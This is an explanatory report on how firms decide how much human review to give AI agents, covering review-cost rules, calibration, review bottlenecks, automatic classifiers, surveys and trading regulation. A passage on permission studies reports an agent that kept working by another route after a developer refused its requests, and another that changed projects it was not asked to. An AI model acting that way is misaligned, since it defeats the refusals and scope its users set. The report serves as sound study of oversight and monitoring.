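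The firm can review far fewer actions if it knows which ones could cause a ruinous error. If only 1% could, reviewing those 2,500 costs $12,500 a year, and each $5 check prevents an expected loss of $320. The ordinary rule clearly favors these reviews, which was not apparent when the loss was averaged over all 250,000 actions. Because the checks catch only 80% of errors, the firm still faces a 5% chance of ruin. To reach 1%, it would need a second check that catches errors the first misses, or a hard limit that keeps any single loss below its reserves.

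### Reviewing what the agent is unsure about

A firm can also have people review only the actions the agent is unsure about. The idea comes from pattern recognition, in which software sorts inputs such as images into categories. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for when such software should decline to answer. It declines when its chance of being wrong exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a refusal. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with this approach.

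For an agent, a refusal means sending the action to a person. If the agent's stated confidence really is its chance of being right, then 1 minus that confidence is the error rate for the action, and Chow's rule becomes the review rule:

**review if (1 − confidence) × d × L > c**

If a review costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, the firm should review a $200 refund when the agent is less than 96.9% confident. For a possible loss of $1,000, the cut-off is 99.4%.

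Selective review can greatly reduce the number of actions a person must check. If an agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 actions, and 70 of them fall among the 1,000 actions with the lowest confidence scores, then reviewing only those 1,000 includes 70% of the errors with 10% of the work.

| Actions reviewed | Cost | Errors caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 least confident | $5,000 | 56 | $89 |
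| Other 9,000 | $45,000 | 24 | $1,875 |
| All 10,000 | $50,000 | 80 | $625 |

If an error costs $1,000, the firm should review only the first 1,000 actions. Reviewers may also catch a larger share of the errors in this smaller group, because 7% of its actions are wrong and people find errors more easily when they are frequent.

The method fails when the agent assigns high confidence to wrong actions. An agent that has misread the refund policy may assign every wrong refund the same high confidence as the right ones, so none of the wrong refunds reaches a reviewer. Discrimination is uneven in current agents, and for one of the newest models in the Princeton study it was barely better than guessing on customer service tasks. With no discrimination at all, reviewing the 1,000 actions with the lowest confidence in the example would be no better than reviewing 1,000 at random. They would contain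 only 10 errors, and reviewers would catch eight of them for the same $5,000.

Poor calibration can also make the rule skip checks that are worth paying for. If an agent reports 99.9% confidence but is right only 95% of the time, the rule allows an action that could lose $1,000 to go unchecked, although the expected loss is $50 and a check costs $5. Showing that an agent is right at least 99.4% of the time when it reports that level of confidence, which is the cut-off, takes about 480 trials without an error.

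A firm can guard against both problems by also reviewing a random sample of the actions the agent is confident about. If 300 sampled actions contain no errors, the error rate in that group is probably below 1%. The sample won't reveal rare severe errors, so a person should review any action that could cause one, however confident the agent is.

### Checking limits the savings

When a person checks everything, the checking time limits how much the agent can save. If a task takes an employee 60 minutes to do and 20 minutes to check, full review saves at most two thirds of the employee's time, even if the agent works instantly and for free. Rework reduces the saving further:

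**share of time saved = 1 − (checking time + share redone × time to redo) / time to do the task**

If the employee has to redo 10% of the tasks from the start, each task takes 26 minutes on average and the time saved falls to 57%. The time saved falls to 37% if 30% of the tasks need redoing, and to zero if 67% do.

Checking time also limits output. An employee who could do eight of these tasks in an eight-hour day can check 24, so output can at most triple. If the agent produces 100 tasks a day, the firm can hire three or four more reviewers, let 76 tasks a day pile up, or check less. Reviewing only a quarter of the tasks would cut the average checking time to five minutes and raise the maximum saving to 92%.

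### What happened when a company tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that faced this problem. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

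Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Because developers started using AI in different months, the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change at the same time. Their main estimate is that using AI increased output about 1.5-fold, but the size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use it.

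The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

Although the share of changes with a commented human review fell, volume tripled, which implies that the number of such changes rose by roughly two thirds. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers weren't necessarily careless, since a silent approval may follow a careful reading of a simple change.

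Human review also became slower. Changes the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to decision than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Among changes that received a commented review, the slowest tenth at first took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes bypassed this review queue.

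The study by He and colleagues found no sign that quality fell. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Bug fixes would have been more likely if the AI's code had needed an unusual amount of repair.

This result is evidence against the idea that less human review means worse code. The automatic reviews may have caught as much as the human ones they replaced, or the human reviews may never have caught much. The damage may also not have shown up yet, since reversals and quick fixes don't measure security holes, outages or code that becomes hard to maintain. And even if the share of faulty changes stays the same, a company that triples its volume of changes will have three times as many faulty ones.

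The company was an especially favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new code repositories. It was also reviewing code, which programmers can usually restore to an earlier version. A bank that let a third of its payments through without human review could not assume the same result.

Review is less consistent in public software projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before AI agents were in use.

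Some projects seem to review the wrong changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI help closed without an explicit review. It also found that contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. These contributors probably make more errors because they don't know the code as well, so the review rule would send their changes to a person first.

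AI-generated code can take people more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human code. He et al. found no increase in rounds at their company, but they did find more comments and longer waits.

### Is verification the scarce resource?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the whole economy faces this company's problem. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

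**cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show / expert's experience**

A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while a venture capital investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Experienced people can judge sooner, but they cost more. For example, a junior reviewer who takes 30 minutes at $40 an hour costs $20 per check, while an expert who takes 10 minutes at $150 an hour costs $25.

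In this model, a task is safe to automate if the agent is cheaper than a worker and verification costs less than a budget B, the most a firm would pay for it. As agents improve, more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms still have an incentive to automate these tasks, because they keep the savings while others bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues also share Bainbridge's concern that skilled reviewers will become scarce.

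The review rule puts a value on B, since a check is worth at most e × d × L. It also exposes a weakness in the model by Catalini and colleagues, which treats agents' unverified work as adding risk but no productive output. If an agent issues $20 refunds with a 1% error rate, uncaught errors cost the firm an average of 20 cents per refund. Checking each refund for $5 would cost more than it saves, and the unchecked refunds are still useful.

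The formula also counts waiting as labour, although an investor who waits five years for a result can do other work in the meantime. Delay matters mainly because an error can repeat or grow before anyone finds it, which raises L.

The data from He and colleagues fit the first half of the argument. Code became easier to write, reviewers could not keep up, and the company released more changes that no person had checked. The second half predicts hidden damage, which the study did not find. But reversals within a few weeks are a poor test of damage that may take years to appear, so supporters can reasonably say it is too early to tell. They would have a stronger case if they named a measurable harm and a date by which it should appear.

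### The weakest task

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, offer a more hopeful account. They build on a model by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A product requires many tasks, and their qualities multiply:

**quality of the whole = q1 × q2 × … × qn**

If each task's quality is between 0 and 1 and the qualities are multiplied together, the overall quality can't be higher than that of the weakest task. Suppose nine tasks have a quality of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.6, which gives an overall quality of 0.55. Raising the nine good tasks to 0.999 increases the overall quality only to 0.59, but raising the weak one to 0.9 increases it to 0.82.

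In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker spends longer on the rest and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can take more care over strategy. The remaining human work may then become more valuable, and the worker's income may rise.

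On this view, automation should give people more time for careful review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people used the time to produce more code instead, and each reviewer's load doubled. This may be because the company's target counted merged pull requests and gave no credit for good reviews. The focus mechanism works only if the firm lets people spend the freed time on the task that limits quality.

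They also predicted that firms may adopt several kinds of automation together, because automating one task changes the return on automating others. This prediction fits the evidence better, since the company began to rely on AI reviewers within months of setting its target for AI-written code, although one company is weak evidence.

Multiplying task qualities suits a chain of tasks that must all succeed, such as preparing and filing a tax return, but not a review. Adding another essential task with a quality below 1 lowers the quality of the whole, while adding a reviewer usually raises it, because an error takes effect only if the agent makes it and the reviewer misses it. A poor reviewer can still delay the work, but a reviewer who catches 60% of errors does not limit the quality of the result to 60%.

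### Can cheaper checking remove the bottleneck?

One way to reduce the burden of review is to check less often. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. When AI performs several steps in a row, a person checks only the last, so one check covers the whole chain. Suppose a job has five steps, AI gets each right 95% of the time, and a check takes four minutes. If the person checks every step and the AI repeats those that fail, checking takes about 21 minutes on average. If the person checks only the final result and the AI repeats the whole chain when it is wrong, checking takes about five minutes.

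That saving depends on a final check that can reveal an error from any earlier step and takes no longer as the chain grows. A reader may not be able to tell from a finished report that the agent used last year's data. A final check also comes too late if an earlier step sent an email or moved money. Demirer and colleagues find that people tend to give AI consecutive steps, as their model predicts, but this finding doesn't measure how many errors people catch at the end.

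AI can also do the checking, which is the stronger argument against a lasting bottleneck. If computing makes work cheaper to produce, it should also make it cheaper to inspect. At a 1% error rate, an automatic check that cost 5 cents and caught 80% of errors would be worth running on any action that could lose more than $6.25. It would also reduce the error rate among the remaining actions to about 0.2%. A $5 human check that caught 80% of those errors would then be worth running only on actions that could lose more than $3,125, up from $625 without the automatic check.

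Human review looks even less worthwhile if people miss the same errors as the software. Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the automatic check had missed. At that catch rate, the threshold in this example would be $50,000. Similarly, AI review replaced part of human review at the software company with no visible increase in reversals.

Catalini and colleagues reply that an AI reviewer may share the agent's blind spots and give false confidence. The evidence on correlated errors supports them, but it doesn't show that human checks are better. They also define human verification as the part of the work that nobody has yet learned to measure, and they count checking as ordinary execution once a test can do it. By that definition, human verification can stay scarce no matter how much checking is automated, so the practical question is how much work software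 still can't check well.

People still have to test how well the software checks actions, since the Meta judges performed no better than chance. This is cheap for common errors. Reviewing 300 approved actions at $5 each costs $1,500, whether the software approved 10,000 or 10 million, and finding no errors shows that fewer than about 1% of all approved actions are wrong. To show that ruinous errors occur less than once in a million actions, people would have to review about three million actions and find no such errors, which would cost $15 million.

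## How much oversight firms keep

A firm can use the review rule to decide which checks are worth making. Firms rarely publish the checks they make, so the evidence comes mainly from surveys, interviews and AI companies' usage data. It shows that most business agents work within tight limits, and that people approve fewer actions individually as they get used to an agent.

### Agents in business use in 2025

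*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It draws on interviews with 20 teams that had deployed agents and a survey of 306 people who build them, conducted between April and November 2025. The main survey results cover 86 systems in full use or in a pilot.

Of the 60 builders who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said it takes fewer than five. A limit like this stops errors from building up. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the agent has a 99% chance of getting each one right. Without checks, it completes 37% of its tasks correctly. If a person checks the work after every 10 steps and corrects 80% of the stretches that contain errors, the success rate rises to about 82%, with ten checks per task.

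In 16 of the 20 interviews, the team had also set the order of the agent's work in advance. One agent that prepares requests for medical insurance approval looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. It chooses how to do each part but can't change the sequence. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

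Other limits reduced the damage an error could do. One agent that investigates software failures could write reports for engineers but could not change the live system. About half of the surveyed systems (52%) served the firm's own employees, and 40% served outside customers. Teams said they started with employees because mistakes did less harm there and colleagues could correct them. Two thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for a person to look at the result.

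The study's other well-known figure is that 74% of teams rely on human evaluation. This is the share of 31 builders who use people to judge whether the agent's output is correct, either during development or in use. It doesn't measure how many actions a person approves or how many firms require approval. Builders could name several methods, and 52% also named a model that acts as a judge. Some teams required approval, such as one whose engineers carry out the agent's proposed repairs themselves. Others sent people only the answers a model judge was unsure about, plus a random sample of the rest.

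### What the 2025 figures can't show

With so few answers, sampling error alone means the true shares could be anywhere from 56% to 79% for the 10-step limit and from 57% to 86% for human evaluation. The researchers also recruited the builders through conferences, an online course and their own professional networks rather than at random, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

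The study also includes only agents that reached a pilot or full use. It shows that firms deploy tightly limited agents, but without failed projects for comparison, it can't show that the limits made those agents succeed. Some agents may take few steps because their tasks are short. Teams said they limited steps because problems were difficult, planning was unpredictable and they needed speed, so reliability was not the only reason.

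Pan and colleagues call reliability the top challenge in developing agents. In the survey, 38% of builders gave first priority to "core technical performance", compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. But that category also includes scalability, so some of the 38% may have worried more about serving enough users than about wrong answers. The interviews are better evidence for their claim, since several teams said errors became more common as tasks grew more complex.

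### More agents since then

Agents have spread since the survey closed. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Growth elsewhere has been less even. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. At firms with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their firm was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller firms, the share stayed at 22%.

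No more than 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in any single function. Scaling was most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. About one in ten said that running costs had limited their use of agents, so a firm may use few agents for reasons other than worry about errors.

These figures don't measure how much oversight firms keep, because a firm counts as scaling agents whether its agents send replies themselves or only draft them for employees to send. The survey's closest evidence on oversight concerns its "high performers", the 6% of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and with significant value. Their firms were more likely than others to have decided when a person must check a model's output. Checking may have helped these firms profit from AI, or well-run firms may be more likely to do both.

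Firms have also cut fewer jobs than they expected. In 2025, 32% of respondents predicted that AI would shrink their firm's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. The survey didn't cover whether any of the remaining staff were there to check AI's work.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic directly observed how Claude Code users supervised the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

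The same experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic's explanation is that new users seldom need to interrupt because they stop mistakes by refusing the agent's requests, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gain experience.

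Part of the difference may come from who these users are. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, or worked on harder projects that needed more correction. Their higher interruption rate also doesn't show that they prevented more harm. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

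The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to let the user choose between approaches. Only 11% of stops were to request approval before an action.

Anthropic also studied other companies' agents through the tool calls they made with its models. About 73% of calls seemed to involve a person in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Both figures are probably overestimates, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, which have more steps to approve and therefore more errors predicted by p^n.

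### Can agents handle more than firms allow?

Anthropic concludes from this study that agents can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that existing models could already work for longer than users let them. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

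The study also discusses these turns alongside METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 completes half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the two can't be compared directly, because METR's figure measures human working time.

Few firms would leave an agent alone with important work at a 50% success rate. Under the half-life model, an agent that succeeds 50% of the time on five-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about four minutes. The same agent may therefore have plenty of unused capacity for someone building a prototype and none for someone changing a live payment system.

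Average success is also a poor measure of the risk of rare, severe errors. Suppose a firm stops reviewing an agent's 250,000 actions a year and saves $2 on each, or $500,000 in total. If the reviews would have prevented one $4 million error every five years, the firm loses an average of $800,000 a year to save that $500,000. Yet in about four years out of five, no such error would occur, and managers would conclude that the reviews had been unnecessary. Users who trust an agent more after hundreds of good sessions are relying on the same kind of evidence.

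Anthropic concedes that a single error can have serious consequences and that its averages may hide riskier uses. Nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where people can test the result. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's answer may take as much expertise as producing it.

The claim is more convincing for approvals that achieve little. If users miss most dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers later did, a firm loses little protection by dropping those approvals. This supports Anthropic's advice that regulators should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. But intervening takes time, so a person monitoring an agent can stop a long series of wrong refunds but not a deletion that takes nine seconds.

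### Automatic review becomes the default

Six months later, on 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic initially kept the mode optional for Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through cloud providers, to give their administrators time to review the change. Administrators can set the starting mode for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off.

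In late October the company announced the same default for most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing theirs. By 12 November auto mode was the starting mode in Claude Code on every plan, so large customers got the same default as everyone else, but with more time and the right to refuse it.

Whether the new default reduced oversight depended on how users had handled permission requests. Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Auto mode would add a check for these users but remove one for anyone who read every request carefully. However, users who had already set another default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch, so those who had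 turned all checks off were among the least affected.

Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests. These users chose the mode themselves, so they may have been more productive anyway.

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, collects accounts from three of Anthropic's customers. All of them praise the product, as one would expect of stories that a vendor selects. Their exceptions are more informative, because a vendor has little reason to advertise them:

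- Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding. When the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out.
- Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, approves each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he says.
- Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, has configured the agent so that it can't send messages or emails without his approval.

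Zhou also described an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests for him to read in the morning. Nobody watched it overnight, but a person still had to review its code before it reached the product. The agent had a measurable target and could test each attempt, which is rarely possible with customer complaints.

### What developers refuse to hand over

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (October 2026) found similar exceptions among a wider group in *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of permission decisions. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

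| Response to an agent's request | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| More likely to grant read-only access | 98% |
| More likely to grant access in an isolated environment | 82% |
| Less likely to let it delete files | 69% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 62% |
| Would never grant access to email or other personal information | 59% |
| Would never grant full administrative control of a machine | 56% |
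| Would never let it delete anything | 23% |

These answers roughly follow how severe a mistake would be and whether it could be undone. One developer, who was wary of deletion requests, relied on backups to recover from mistakes, but a backup doesn't help once an agent has disclosed a password. Salerno and colleagues suggest telling users in each permission request whether and how they can undo the action.

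How carefully people examined a request also depended on factors unrelated to its risk. A third said they had become less careful over time. One developer said that, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they read none of the code and only tested that it ran. A firm with a strict review policy may therefore get the least review in the week before a deadline.

The survey relies on volunteers' reports of their own behavior. Almost half claimed to read permission requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with how rarely Anthropic's testers noticed a dangerous one. People who said they would "never" give an agent administrative control may not get the chance to refuse if they have turned off permission requests.

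Refusing one action doesn't always stop what the user was worried about. One developer refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The agent stopped asking but carried on another way, and the developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. Another developer gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it also changed others, which it was permitted but not asked to do. Salerno and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

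They also argue that software should not treat repeated approval as a preference. Otherwise, a tired user who approves deletions without paying attention one afternoon could teach the agent to stop asking about them from then on.

### People who do the agent's work

Companies sometimes have people finish tasks that an agent can't complete. In September 2026 Meta tested this with Muse, its personal agent, which can phone businesses to book a haircut or ask whether an item is in stock. Human contractors placed some of the calls, according to a Reuters report based on internal posts (*Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, The Business Times).

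A Meta vice-president wrote that human callers had a success rate of 95% to 98% in some tests, compared with a lower, unstated rate for the agent. The agent was not always at fault. Shivam recounts in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* that an insurance company repeatedly hung up on one employee's agent after recognising an automated caller. A better model would not have helped if the company refused to talk to any machine.

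The contractors weren't overseeing the agent in the sense used here, since they made the calls themselves rather than checking or correcting the agent's. They also brought a new risk, as employees worried that private information would reach call-centre workers. One employee found that a contractor had made a racist reference during a call about his internet bill. The vice-president admitted that Meta should have disclosed the practice before testing it, and withdrew the feature for the time being. Meta's spokesperson said that employees' response had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that the company would release the feature only with proper disclosure.

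Google had used people in the same way. In 2019 about a quarter of calls by Duplex, its booking system, started with a human caller, and people had to step in on 15% of the rest. A person therefore took part in roughly 36% of calls. A customer who saw only the completed bookings would have overestimated what the software could do alone. A firm makes the same mistake if it judges an agent by a vendor's completion rate without asking how many people work behind it.

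### Duties that don't depend on the error rate

Firms keep some controls because the law requires them, however rarely the system makes a mistake. Financial trading has had such rules for years, and most require limits and monitoring rather than approval of each order.

In the United States, the SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. Before an order reaches the market, their systems must block it if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. The rule applies whether a person, a conventional program or an AI agent creates the order. Knight Capital broke it in 2012 because its account limit didn't stop any orders.

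The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, part of a law known as MiFID II, also require limits on orders, but they give people a definite role. The trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk-control team must both monitor it in real time, and the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. The firm must keep both this human-on-the-loop oversight and the hard limits, even if its agent has a good record.

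Guidance written specifically for AI agents is much looser. FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that supervises US brokers, already requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision. *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, applies that duty to AI. Its list of risks includes agents that act without human approval or beyond their authority. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop and how to record and restrict an agent's actions, but it doesn't name any action that a person must approve.

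The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the report as expecting at least some human oversight, adapted quality-control testing, or both. On that reading, a broker might satisfy FINRA with good tests instead of a human reviewer, but it would have to show that its supervisory system was reasonable.

Brokers seem to be at an early stage with agents. FINRA found that their most common use of generative AI was summarising documents and extracting information. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, describes conversations between FINRA's staff and numerous firms about agents. The kinds the industry is starting to explore include agents that choose trading strategies and execute the trades, with varying amounts of human oversight. Ruppert doesn't say how many firms use such agents or how much the firms let them trade.

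Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further than FINRA's guidance, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it does not apply yet. High-risk uses include hiring and dismissing staff and assessing a person's creditworthiness. Developers will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override outputs and stop the system.

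For most high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision. It also doesn't cover every severe error. An agent that deletes a company's database while fixing a program would usually fall outside the high-risk category, although it could do more financial damage than a wrong credit decision.

### Why oversight stays

Firms keep people involved for several reasons, and a more reliable agent would remove only some of them.

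| Reason | Example | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | A person steps in after 10 steps | Evidence of a low enough error rate |
| Liability | An engineer checks changes to live systems | Smaller losses, or someone else bearing them |
| Regulation | Limits on orders before they reach the market | A change in the law |
| Habit | Users keep the approval setting they started with | A different default |
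| Other people's wishes | A business hangs up on automated callers | Their consent |

The evidence is strongest for unreliability, but much of that unreliability is unmeasured. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers. They relied on comparisons of versions in use, user feedback and monitoring. Some had little choice, because an AI agent's mistake in insurance may only appear months later as a financial loss. These firms might keep the same reviewers even if a new model made a tenth as many errors, because they couldn't show the improvement.

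Liability is harder to separate from unreliability, because fewer errors also mean fewer claims. The two differ when errors are rare but the firm, or a particular employee, would have to answer for one. Air Canada had to honour its chatbot's promise even though there was no evidence of how often the chatbot was wrong. Kunsman checks live systems by hand for a similar reason. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be, and he remains responsible for any mistake.

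The amount of oversight can depend on whether users habitually keep the default settings. Anthropic acknowledges that new users approved each action partly because that was Claude Code's default. In August it changed the default, and many users presumably stopped approving each action without deciding to. Such a change is not evidence that the agent had become safe enough for their work.

Customers' wishes are the least studied of these reasons. Examples include the insurer that hung up on Meta's agent and Magnussen's dislike of letting an agent write to people for him. An agent could face both objections even if it never made a mistake.
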